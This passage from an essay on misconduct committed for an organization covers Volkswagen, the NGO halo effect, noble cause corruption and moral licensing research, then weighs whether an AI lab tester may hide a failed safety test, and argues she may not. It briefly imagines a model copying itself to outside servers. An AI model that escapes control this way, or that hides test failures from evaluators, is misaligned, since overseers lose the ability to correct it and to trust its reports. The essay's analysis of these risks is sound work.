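Li and colleagues call the Volkswagen scandal a prominent example of UPB. The scheme was unethical and helped the company sell cars. But a guilty plea is better evidence of what people did and knew than of whether they did it for the company's sake.

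Some facts are consistent with identification as a motive. Liang had worked for Volkswagen since 1983, more than two decades before the new engine. Every honest solution open to him and his colleagues would also have hurt the company, whether they built a less attractive car, delayed it or stayed out of the American market. Attached employees are most likely to start making excuses when they face this kind of problem. But the same facts fit career interest just as well, because an engineer who has spent his working life in one department has a lot to lose if its most important project fails.

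There is more direct evidence of pressure, at least toward the end. The employee who told the authorities the truth was disobeying supervisors, so some of those who kept quiet may have been following orders, which Wang and colleagues would call compulsory UPB. Fear probably also mattered more over time. In 2006, the engineers could still have abandoned the idea and accepted a disappointing engine. By 2015, telling the truth meant admitting to a crime, and anyone who destroyed a document was protecting himself as well as Volkswagen.

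IAV, an engineering company that worked for Volkswagen, also pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. IAV's staff had a different employer, so their part in the scheme is easier to explain by a wish to keep an important client than by identification with Volkswagen.

Identification is therefore a plausible motive for some of the people involved, but the record doesn't establish it for any of them. To establish it, we would need to know what the engineers said to one another in 2006, and whether those with little to gain were as willing to take part as those hoping for promotion. The motives of the employee who finally spoke up are just as unclear. Speaking up meant disobeying supervisors, which looks disloyal, but it may have helped Volkswagen more than anything else anyone did that summer if the regulators were going to find out anyway.

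## How a moral mission can excuse misconduct

Charities, police forces and vaccine makers have a moral mission, a purpose that their members regard as morally important beyond profit. The engineers at Volkswagen could tell themselves that the company needed the sales, but people who work for an organization with a moral mission have a better excuse. They can say that they broke a rule for the patients or the victims, and they may well believe it.

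Suppose the valve company mainly supplies water treatment plants in poor countries, and the engineer joined it for that reason. She might reason that if the company loses the contract, several towns will wait another year for clean water, so she ought to leave the failed valve out of her report. This is justification, because she thinks the end excuses this particular act. Or, without thinking about the towns, she might feel that someone who has spent eight years bringing people clean water can allow herself a lapse, which is moral licensing. Her leeway here comes from years of honest work or the organization's good name, whereas in the research on guilt and pride, the wrongdoing itself was the good deed that earned it.

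Justification covers only acts that seem to serve the mission. The engineer can use it to excuse the test report but hardly to excuse padding her expenses, and she can no longer use it for the report if a colleague points out that a burst valve would shut the plant down. Licensing would excuse either act, because it rests on the good she has already done. Justification can therefore explain UPB directly, while licensing predicts laxer behavior in general, which may or may not benefit the employer.

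### Idealizing a charity

Most research on justification in organizations with a moral mission concerns nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), which include most international charities. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, a researcher at the Rotterdam School of Management, used to advise the United Nations and NGOs on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. She recalls in *The NGO Halo effect* that these organizations typically had safeguards an auditor could check, but that these did not always work. She wondered whether people in NGOs thought good organizations didn't need safeguards.

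The NGO halo effect is the tendency of a charity's members to idealize its mission, morals and people, which can lead to or hide misconduct. In *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness*, de Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs (2024) argue that the trouble starts when members go beyond thinking well of their charity, glorifying what is good about it and putting that above other considerations. The mechanism differs depending on whether they glorify the mission, the morals or the people.

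Members who glorify their organization's mission may come to think that it justifies anything that advances the mission. Bandura calls this moral justification, one of the forms of moral disengagement. In a typical case, a charity's staff tell donors that they repaired 200 wells when they repaired 150. They may reason that the extra donations will pay for the missing 50 and more.

Moral superiority comes from glorifying the organization's morals. Members put their own values above the law or other people's norms. In Erasmus Magazine's *Why charities sometimes do bad things*, de Bruin Cardoso gives the example of Greenpeace illegally blocking roads because it thinks this is necessary to persuade the government to do more about the climate. The example is debatable because protesters who block a road do so openly and explain why, and many people regard that as a legitimate way to object to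 a policy. An engineer who secretly drops a test result may be just as sure that she knows better than the rules, but the customer can't object because he doesn't know she has broken one.

Members who glorify their colleagues may develop moral naivety, the belief that people who work for a moral cause are inherently good. They then see little need for a code of conduct, or don't enforce the one they have. De Bruin Cardoso (2025) gives the example of leniency after serious misconduct, from which staff infer that the organization takes ethical behavior for granted. A manager who hears that a field worker has bullied local staff might decide that he was exhausted and give him another chance. De Bruin Cardoso told May that admitting a colleague's misconduct forces people to ask hard questions about their own identity as good people, so it is easier to play the misconduct down (May (2024), *'NGO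 halo effect' associated with unethical behaviour in & by charities*).

In cases of naivety, someone other than the wrongdoer usually makes the excuse. A bully, for example, may not think about the mission, but he gets away with bullying because his colleagues assume that nobody who gave up a better salary to dig wells would bully anyone. Naivety therefore explains why misconduct goes undetected or unpunished better than it explains why it begins.

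### What 34 interviews show

For *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023), de Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues interviewed 34 staff and volunteers from NGOs around the world. The interviews yielded 151 cases of unethical behavior of 17 types, ranging from financial mismanagement to abuse. The researchers related 139 of the cases (92 percent) to the halo effect. They attributed 45 percent of all cases to moral naivety, 25 percent to moral superiority and 22 percent to moral justification.

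Trusting colleagues too much thus accounted for twice as many cases as the belief that the end justifies the means, so a charity that worries only about zealots who lie for the cause may be watching the wrong people. The most commonly mentioned misconduct was corrupt recruitment, such as favoritism and nepotism, which came up in 47 percent of the interviews. Neither hiring a relative nor sexual harassment helps the mission, so neither is UPB. Much of what the halo seems to permit is therefore ordinary misconduct that an idealistic workplace failed to stop.

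The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers both chose the cases from the interviews and decided which mechanism each one fitted. The mechanisms are broad, and naivety is especially easy to find, since nearly every offender who goes unpunished has a colleague who trusted him too much. If someone coded 151 cases from valve manufacturers in the same way, naivety might be just as common, even though those companies aren't usually seen as having a moral mission. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of this misconduct is related to moral missions. The interviews also started from wrongdoing, so they provide no evidence about people who idealized their charity and behaved well. De Bruin Cardoso and colleagues could not conclude that the halo was the only or the main cause of these cases.

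### Surveys of charity staff

De Bruin Cardoso surveyed 256 employees of various charities in 2023. According to May, respondents strongly believed that their cause was "sacred" and "extraordinarily important", and unethical behavior rose with how much they glorified their charity's mission, morals and people. Her dissertation, *The Dark Side of the NGO Halo*, draws on two studies with 804 participants in total and describes the effect of this glorification (the "halo") on unethical behavior as positive, significant and "moderate".

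A moderate correlation is commonly taken to be about 0.3. If she means that, the halo and unethical behavior share about 9 percent of their variance, compared with 3.5 percent for identification and UPB in the pooled data of Dadaboyev and colleagues. *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, by De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, introduced and validated the first questionnaire for measuring this link. They too found a significant association between the halo and unethical behavior, and it held for idealized missions, morals and people.

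These surveys are better evidence than the interviews because they compare people who idealize their charity with people who don't. But the measures may overlap, as in research on UPB. De Bruin Cardoso told May that staff strongly believed in achieving the mission by any means necessary. If the questionnaire counts this belief as part of the halo, it partly measures willingness to break rules. Naivety could bias the results the other way, because people who idealize their colleagues should notice less of their misconduct.

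As with identification, the surveys can't show whether belief in the mission or the misconduct came first. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs, is one of the theories behind the halo effect, and it could work in reverse, with people believing more strongly in the mission after they misbehave. A fundraiser who has already inflated the charity's results may feel better if she decides that the cause is sacred.

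### Police officers and public servants

Scholars of policing described something similar well before anyone wrote about charities. *Police Ethics* (Crank and Caldero, 2000) examines "noble cause corruption", or corruption in the name of good ends. According to *Rethinking Noble Cause Corruption* (Kleinig, 2002), the term had emerged over the previous 14 years. For example, a detective who is certain that a suspect is a rapist but can't prove it might falsely write in his statement that he saw the man throw away a knife. He expects no bonus or promotion, and he thinks he is protecting the next victim.

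The detective's reasoning is close to moral justification, with some moral superiority added, since he trusts his own view of the man's guilt over a court's. (The next section covers whether such an argument is ever sound.) Unlike the engineer, he may do nothing for his organization by lying, and the lie could ruin the police force in court, so it counts as UPB only if he also means to help the force. Loyalty to a mission usually leads to the same actions as loyalty to an organization, but a person can act on the first without the second.

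Research on policing has described this kind of misconduct more than measured it. *Noble Cause Corruption Revisited*, a review published in 2017 after three decades of scholarly interest, found that the research was still exploratory and had no clear, common definition. The review compares noble cause corruption with 55 related concepts from other fields and proposes a more precise term, "task-related rule-breaking behavior", which it links most closely to a few of those concepts, including UPB.

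*The Noble Cause* (2007) was an early attempt to measure belief in the noble cause. It surveyed deputies in one sheriff's office in the western United States, using twelve statements. Their answers fell into three separate groups, so the noble cause may be several attitudes instead of one. The study found no link between these attitudes and how much crime and disorder the deputies perceived around them. It didn't test whether the attitudes were linked to the deputies' own rule-breaking, so it leaves open whether those who believe in the noble cause are more likely to lie in a statement. Deputies who endorsed the noble cause tended to think better of their administrators, though not consistently.

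Research on public service motivation, a person's wish to serve the public interest, comes closer to testing justification. Ripoll and Schott (2020), in *Does public service motivation foster justification of unethical behavior?*, gave more than 1,500 citizens of Catalonia two short scenarios about unethical behavior. They found initial support for the idea that highly motivated people judge such behavior differently when it protects the public interest, as they see it, than when it puts that interest at risk. Justification predicts this difference but licensing doesn't, because a person's good record is the same whichever end the act serves. However, the study asked citizens to judge scenarios and did not observe employees at work.

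The same motivation can also make people more honest. In a survey experiment with more than 5,000 employees of Chile's central government, bringing this motivation to mind made them more willing to report ethical problems to management. An official who cares about the public may see a false report as a betrayal of the people he serves. The engineer's wish to bring people clean water could make her less honest or more honest, depending on whether she thinks of the towns waiting for the plant or the operators standing next to the valve.

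### Does a good deed license a bad one?

Psychologists have run far more experiments on moral licensing than on justification in organizations. Usually, some participants do, recall or imagine a good deed, others do something neutral, and everyone then gets a chance to behave badly. In the best-known early studies, published by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, people who had first rejected openly prejudiced statements were more likely to give a discriminatory answer to a later question about hiring.

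There are two common explanations for why a good deed can make a later bad one easier to excuse. One is that the good deed earns moral credit, which offsets the bad one. The other is that the good deed acts as a credential that changes how the later act looks. For example, a manager who has just hired a black applicant can reject the next black applicant without seeming racist to himself or anyone else.

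Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants to estimate how much worse people behave after doing good. They found an effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If that estimate is right, the effect is small: the average person who has just done good behaves worse than about 62 percent of the people who haven't. But the studies averaged only about 81 participants, and the published ones found larger effects than the unpublished ones, as we would expect if researchers and journals tended to drop studies that found nothing.

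Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this bias. They started from a slightly larger 2017 meta-analysis, which had estimated the effect at 0.32. After removing duplicates and fixing errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that had been entered twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, they had 76 results with an average of 0.27. They then applied two corrections.

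The first correction uses the fact that small studies are imprecise, so they reach statistical significance only if they happen to find a large effect. If journals prefer significant results, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones. Kuper and Bott fitted a line through the results:

expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

A study with 64 participants has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so the line predicts an effect of 0.29. With 1,000 participants, the standard error is about 0.06 and the predicted effect falls to 0.04. For a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, the predicted effect is −0.05 (95 percent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16), or no licensing.

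The second correction estimates how much less likely journals are to publish nonsignificant results and adjusts the average for the missing ones. It gave 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. The two methods' results differ partly because the second depends on which results journals are assumed to favor. If journals also favor results that only come close to significance, as some in licensing studies did, the second estimate drops to about 0.05 or lower. The first method can also overcorrect when a real effect exists. Kuper and Bott concluded that the average effect is probably very small and that even 0.18 may be too high.

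Large new experiments have mostly found little or no moral licensing. Kuper and Bott cite two sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, that found none, and a multi-laboratory project with 3,134 participants that found an effect of 0.15. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated a study by Monin and Miller with 932 Americans. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers knew the results. Some participants first had the chance to hire a candidate from a disadvantaged group, and all participants then said whom they would prefer for another job. The effect was close to zero when the second choice concerned ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom the researchers included). It reversed when the choice concerned gender (−0.50 to −0.38), with people who had a moral credential giving answers that sounded less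 prejudiced.

That reversal isn't unusual, because one good deed often leads to another. For example, people who agree to a small request for help are more likely to agree to a bigger one. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the earlier meta-analyses had included only studies whose authors expected licensing. When they added comparable studies from other lines of research, bringing the total to 217 results and 31,242 participants, the average effect was 0.04 and not reliably different from zero. That average doesn't mean much alone, because it mixes very different experiments. For openly bad acts such as cheating, which are more relevant here, a prior good deed did seem to make people behave worse (0.25), but that effect also fell to about zero once they corrected for missing studies.

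### When other people are watching

The most recent meta-analysis suggests that licensing may be real in some settings. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and separated those in which someone could observe the participants from those in which nobody could. They had predicted in advance that observation would strengthen the effect. The table gives their estimates beside the earlier ones. (Ferguson and colleagues and Rotella and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d.)

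| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Before correction for missing studies | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Bott | All | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Later act openly bad | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.004, depending on the method |
| Rotella and colleagues | Participants observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues | Participants not observed | 0.13 | −0.01 |

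After correction, the results from observed participants were about nine times as probable if licensing exists as if it doesn't. For unobserved participants, the ratio was about nine to one against licensing. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing has to do with reputation. A person who has shown others that he is decent can behave a little less decently in front of them, because they will probably interpret what he does kindly. When nobody is watching, he has no one to impress, so the earlier good deed makes no difference.

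This would also explain why so many online replications failed, since people who take part at home are usually alone. But the researchers compared different experiments that were not randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved, so those with an observer may differ in other ways, such as taking place in a laboratory or using a more vivid good deed. An effect of 0.51 is also large for this literature. The finding is worth retesting with many participants and random assignment before anyone builds on it.

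If the explanation is right, it casts doubt on the idea that good works license hidden misconduct. The engineer is alone when she leaves the failed valve out of her report, and she takes care that nobody finds out. Rotella and colleagues found no licensing when people were unobserved. Her good record would matter more if a colleague discovered the omission. He might assume that someone so devoted to clean water must have had a reason, and let it go. His leniency would be hard to distinguish from moral naivety.

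De Bruin Cardoso seems to combine the two routes as well. When Erasmus Magazine asked her whether people excuse their conduct because they think they are good, she compared it to eating salad all week and then allowing oneself pizza. She then imagined an aid worker in Haiti who thinks his hard work entitles him to a local woman. This is licensing, since abusing the woman does nothing for the mission and he doesn't pretend it does. Licensing may describe how some offenders think, but her three mechanisms don't depend on it, and the experiments give little reason to think it is common.

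### Workers who cheat a charitable employer

Few licensing experiments involve a real employer. The main exception is *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021), a study of more than 1,500 people hired for short jobs. Some workers learned that the firm supported a good cause, and 24 percent more of them shirked their main duties than of workers who heard nothing about it.

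Chicago Booth Review's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an earlier version of the study, which had more than 3,000 workers. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe images. They paid part of the wage in advance, so workers could cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some workers read that the firm would donate to the education programs of UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. In this earlier version, the donation increased the number of cheaters by 20 percent, and by 30 percent when the message said the firm was donating on the workers' behalf.

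In a second experiment, the donation came out of the workers' wages. Donating 5 percent of the wage increased cheating by 25 percent, and donating 29 percent increased it by 53 percent. Licensing could explain this, but so could resentment. A worker who learns that her employer gave away nearly a third of her pay to look generous may feel that she is owed something.

Another experiment on the same marketplace had the opposite result. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), 697 workers each agreed to make five market research calls for an eyeglasses company. The researchers secretly owned all the phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they knew who had lied about calling. More than 60 percent of the workers lied at least once. Some had read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair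 it sold, while the others had read that the customer got a second pair free. Those who had read about the children misreported an average of 0.65 fewer calls out of five, a slightly larger reduction than the 0.54 from signing an honesty pledge. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since the difference fell just short of significance without statistical controls, and the charitable policy did nothing to stop workers from claiming bonuses for interviews that never happened.

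In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, Burbano and Chiles found that a charitable policy made people less willing to lie to the employer only if they believed the employer was really doing good. It made the others more willing to lie. The believers were apparently less willing because they would feel bad about lying to such a company.

The two experiments may have had different results because of who got credit for the donations. Burbano and Chiles note that in List and Momeni's 2017 working paper, the effect was significant only when the message said the firm was donating on behalf of the workers. Their own message credited the company alone. People can use a good deed to excuse misconduct only if they think of the deed as their own, and most people don't think of their employer's donations that way.

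Strong identification might change this, because a devoted employee may feel that the organization's good works are hers too, even if nobody tells her so. If so, a moral mission would license misconduct mainly among the people most attached to the organization. To test this, researchers would have to measure identification before telling workers about the donation, and neither experiment did. Most of the workers had also known their employer for only a few minutes, too briefly to become attached to it.

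Both experiments measured cheating against the employer, which is the opposite of UPB. People who hesitate to lie to an organization because it does good may also be readier to lie for it, which makes Burbano and Chiles's result less reassuring than it first appears. An engineer who would never cheat a company that brings people clean water might feel that she owes it a favorable test report, even a false one. That would fit the role of reciprocity beliefs in the field studies by Umphress and colleagues, although here the good treatment goes to strangers rather than to the employee.

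In related research, Sam Yam and three colleagues surveyed managers and subordinates in China and the United States and ran online experiments. According to Chicago Booth Review, employees who did more than their job required later felt entitled to misbehave, for example by taking something from the office, but only if they had helped because of outside pressure. Someone who believes in a mission usually helps because she wants to. These results suggest that she is less likely to feel that her employer owes her anything than a colleague whose boss pressures him to volunteer.

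### Justification is the better explanation for organizations

Justification is a better supported explanation than licensing for misconduct on an organization's behalf. It explains why people break rules for the mission, and it fits the answers of the Catalan respondents, who judged an act partly by the end it served. The surveys of charity staff also support justification, although the attitudes they measured could have other explanations. Researchers have tested licensing many more times, but have found little support for it in the tests that resemble secret misconduct.

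Justification has a modest lead over licensing, partly because researchers have tested it less rigorously. They have tested licensing with registered replications and several corrections for missing studies, and its estimated effect shrank from 0.31 to near zero for unobserved acts. Nobody has done comparable tests of the NGO halo, and its association with misconduct might also shrink if they did.

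An experiment could test whether justification or licensing better explains such misconduct. Researchers would recruit staff at several charities, remind some of the good they have done, remind others of what is at stake if the next project fails, and give the rest no reminder. Each person would then get two chances to cheat in private, one to earn money for the charity and one to earn money only for themselves. If justification is the explanation, the reminder of the stakes should increase cheating for the charity but not cheating for oneself. If licensing is the explanation, the reminder of past good deeds should increase both.

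Even a clear result would cover only about half of what de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues heard in their interviews. In the largest group of cases, people trusted a colleague too much to check what he was doing. That could also happen in an organization whose staff never use the mission as an excuse.

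## The argument that a world-saving mission justifies breaking rules

A charity worker who falsely tells donors that his charity repaired 50 wells can say he lied to help a few villages. An employee of a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, may believe that AI could destroy humanity and that her employer makes this less likely. She can then say that she lied for the sake of everyone alive, and almost any lie that helps the company may seem minor compared with the danger.

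Her argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity.
2. This is less likely if a careful lab is among the leaders.
3. To stay among the leaders, a careful lab has to move fast and keep secrets.
4. A small breach of the rules that helps such a lab does less harm than it prevents.

It follows that she may commit some breaches, and perhaps ought to. Many people in the industry accept the first premise. In 2023, the heads of three leading labs signed a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, as the philosopher Toby Ord noted in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The second and third premises also have well-known public defenders. But people can accept all three without accepting the fourth, and the public case for running a frontier lab doesn't depend on it.

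### The public case for a frontier lab

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the basic case for the second premise. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers without such models can't study the most serious problems. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone needs access to them to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and that working on AI might have biased it toward expecting rapid progress.

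Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful lab can influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and copy the practices that help it recruit. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

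Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, published a more hesitant defense. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm but is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks people can be right to do safety work at a company that does more harm than good, so his case for joining doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's overall effect being good.

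Critics doubt that staying at the frontier is the safer course. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. *Anthropic* (Matuschak), a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster.

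The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because a careful lab can apparently accept some delay. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a lab could lose its lead after even a short delay. But the remark, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), comes from a passage in which Amodei explains why Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

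None of these defenders argues for deceiving anyone, and much of their case depends on openness. Other companies can't adopt a safety finding unless it is shared, and the public can't learn much from a risk report that leaves out the bad results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. An employee who hid a failed test to help Anthropic would undermine the plan that is supposed to make the company worth helping.

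The philosopher Seth Lazar, a critic of longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority), gave one of the clearest statements of the fourth premise. The philosopher Richard Chappell recounts in *Astronomical Cake* that Lazar called it "intellectually inconsistent" to believe that the stakes are astronomical and still insist on acting with integrity. If Lazar is right, people who believe in the mission should be willing to lie for it, whatever they say in public.

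### Hiding one failed test

Suppose four labs are racing to build the first AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and each has a 25 percent chance of winning. A safety tester at one of them thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a rival wins and 9 percent if her lab does. Her lab's new model fails one of its ten safety tests. Reporting the failure would delay the model, and she estimates that hiding it would raise her lab's chance of winning from 25 to 27 percent.

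Hiding the test therefore makes her lab 2 percentage points more likely to win, and a win reduces the risk by 1 point, so the gain is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 points. But hiding it also adds some risk, because the test may have found a real danger. The overall effect is

change in risk = added risk − (increase in chance of winning × benefit of winning)

Leaving one line out of a report looks justified whenever the added risk is below 0.02 percentage points. If she estimates the added risk at 0.01 points, the overall risk falls by 0.01 points, or 1 in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, the omission would save an expected 800,000 lives. If her figures are right, it is hard to argue that including the line matters more.

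But suppose the benefit of her lab winning is a tenth of what she estimated, so the risk of catastrophe if it wins is 9.9 percent. The gain then shrinks to 0.002 percentage points, the overall risk rises by 0.008 points, and the same omission causes an expected 640,000 deaths. Nobody knows how to tell a 9 percent risk of catastrophe from a 9.9 percent one. Carlsmith isn't even certain that Anthropic's existence lowers the risk.

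Chappell replies to Lazar that higher stakes make it more important to choose the better option but don't make a disreputable act more likely to be that option. The example of hiding a safety test supports him. The number of lives at stake multiplies both the gain from hiding the test and the added risk of catastrophe, so it can't change which is larger. High stakes do outweigh ordinary harms, such as misleading a customer about a minor feature, but not an added risk of the same catastrophe.

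If testers at all four labs reason the same way and each hides a failed test, their competitive gains cancel and every lab is back at a 25 percent chance of winning. The added risks remain, so the world is 0.04 points worse off than if all four had told the truth. The testers can't all be right about their own employers, because four labs can't all be safer than the average of their rivals. Yet each tester would still lose, by her own figures, if she were the only honest one, because her lab's chance of winning would fall by 2 points.

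The tester has also assumed that nobody will find out. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of exposure, and that exposure would lower her lab's chance of winning by 20 points because staff would leave and governments would stop trusting it. On average, hiding the test would then lower the lab's chance of winning by 0.2 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2).

The table gives each result in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

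| Assumption | Gain from better odds of winning | Added risk | Change in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's own figures | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Benefit of winning is a tenth as large | 0.002 | 0.01 | +0.008 |
| All four labs hide a test | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| 10 percent chance of costly exposure | −0.002 | 0.01 | +0.012 |

These numbers are invented, and some other numbers would favor hiding the test. For example, if the test was faulty, the added risk might be close to zero. But then she could report the failure and explain why it doesn't matter.

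### Judging one's own importance

The tester is estimating how much the world gains if her employer wins, and her career, friendships and perhaps her shares depend on the answer. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people should distrust such estimates. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they seek power for the good of the group, while other instincts turn that power to their own benefit, and he calls this running on "corrupted hardware". People can't detect the bias by introspection, because a biased judgment feels like a plain fact.

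Yudkowsky proposes a rule that holds even when breaking it seems justified: "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe." He still judges acts by their consequences, but he argues that people with untrustworthy judgment get better results by following the rule than by deciding each case for themselves.

A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose hiding a result is for the best in 10 of every 1,000 cases in which employees consider it. Suppose also that they feel sure hiding it is right in 9 of those 10 cases, and in a fifth of the other 990, which is 198 cases. They would then feel sure in 207 cases and be right in 9 of them, or about 4 percent.

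A defender could reply that 4 percent is enough if the rare successes do far more good than the mistakes do harm. That could be true of someone who tells small lies to prevent a war. At an AI lab, though, the mistakes are hidden safety failures, which can also lead to catastrophe.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky's essay offers no experiments to support it. But the rule depends only on the weaker claim that people's judgments lean toward what benefits them, which is plausible. Self-interest predicts UPB better than attachment to the employer does, at least on the usual measures. Carlsmith similarly worries that his salary, equity and colleagues' influence could distort his views, and he plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

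Even without any bias, some employees will by chance overestimate the benefit of breaking a rule, and they are the ones most likely to break it. If any one of fifty people at a lab could hide a result, a single overestimate is enough for it to be hidden.

### What outsiders can't correct

A person with poor judgment does less harm if others can correct her. The tester's omission prevents correction, because the regulator or evaluator who would have disagreed with her never learns what she left out.

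Her managers may not learn of it either. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that in the worst case its job would be to sound the alarm, and warned that the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot." A failed test could be one of those signs. If loyal employees leave such results out of their reports, executives who sincerely intend to stop could still carry on long after the results would have led them to do so.

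The tester may reply that outsiders will misread the result, so a regulator might block a safe model and a more reckless lab might take the lead. This could happen, but she can give the regulator her explanation along with the result. If she hides the result instead, she is putting her own judgment above everyone else's on a matter where she has more to gain than most of them.

She has a better reply if she suspects that her rivals are already hiding failures. Honesty would then put her lab at a disadvantage, and if her lab really is the safest, the world would be worse off too. She can't solve this alone, and her cheating would leave the other three labs as tempted as before. Evaluators inside every lab could make it much harder for all four to cheat. Amodei has called on governments to require other frontier companies to give evaluators the access that Anthropic has promised.

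### Being worth trusting

Governments, customers and rival labs often have to rely on what a lab reports about its models. If they knew that its staff would hide a failure whenever the stakes seemed high enough, they would doubt every good report, including the true ones. An agreement among labs to slow down would be especially hard to keep, because each lab would wonder what the others were leaving out. Even if the tester's single omission never came to light, outsiders would want to know that she was willing to make it.

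*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that we trust organizations more when they avoid bad behavior because it is wrong than when they avoid it to protect their image. An employee who decides each time whether honesty is worthwhile is harder to rely on than one who doesn't consider lying, even if both have told the truth so far.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord suggested thinking of character as a number, mostly between −1 and 1, that multiplies a person's impact. Someone with great influence and bad character can therefore do enormous harm. The tester's assumption that a win for her lab lowers the risk from 10 to 9 percent depends on the lab being careful, and a lab whose staff hide failed tests may not be. If a win instead raises the risk to 11 percent, increasing the lab's chance of winning by 2 percentage points adds 0.02 points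 to the overall risk, before counting the danger from the test itself.

Ord had in mind Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he wanted to make money in order to give it away. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Ord says he doesn't know what motivated Bankman-Fried, so the case can't show that the mission led to the fraud. Ord also thinks using customers' deposits would have been wrong even if it had saved the company. Chappell argues that the fraud was a bad risk even for the causes Bankman-Fried supported, because it drove away other donors and supporters.

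After FTX collapsed, William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, wrote that a clear-thinking member of his movement "should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", according to the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*. Salon's *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about longtermism* (2022) argues that utopian aims combined with such reasoning have repeatedly led to disaster, and that the more radical form of longtermism would be dangerous if powerful people took it literally. This history is hard to weigh without also counting the idealistic movements that did no such harm. But the worry remains whatever MacAskill intends, because people can accept a philosopher's account of the stakes and ignore his advice about honesty.

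### Real emergencies

Hardly anyone thinks that moral rules hold no matter what is at stake. Chappell notes that many people who think it wrong to kill one person to save five would accept the killing if it were the only way to save the world. Yudkowsky thinks life can force such choices on us, and he calls it "a dodge" to reply that human beings can never be certain enough of the facts to face one. So a defender of rule-breaking for a world-saving mission can fairly say that there must be some exceptions.

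Suppose an engineer on the night shift sees a model copying itself to outside servers. She can't reach anyone with the authority to stop it, so she cuts the power to the data center, which her contract forbids. This costs her employer a lot of money, but most people would thank her. She can see the danger herself, and it gets worse if she waits. In the morning she can show her managers the logs, and they can decide whether she was right.

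The tester, by contrast, wants to prevent a rival from winning because the rival might then be less careful, and it might not win at all. She has time to ask other people, and her plan works only if they never find out. The engineer also had to hurt her employer to deal with her emergency. An employee should suspect her own reasoning if she keeps finding emergencies that require whatever would help the company anyway.

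### Where secrecy becomes deception

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A lab that published the full instructions a model gave for making a dangerous virus would help anyone who wanted to make one. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in the field.

A lab can keep secrets and still be candid as long as people know roughly what it is holding back. Readers of Anthropic's statement know that there is research they can't see. A lab deceives people when it leads them to believe something false, or when it lets them keep believing something false while they rely on the lab to correct them.

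Suppose the test that failed was one of ten that measure whether the model can help someone make a virus. The lab could say any of the following:

- "We don't publish the results of our biological tests." This is secrecy.
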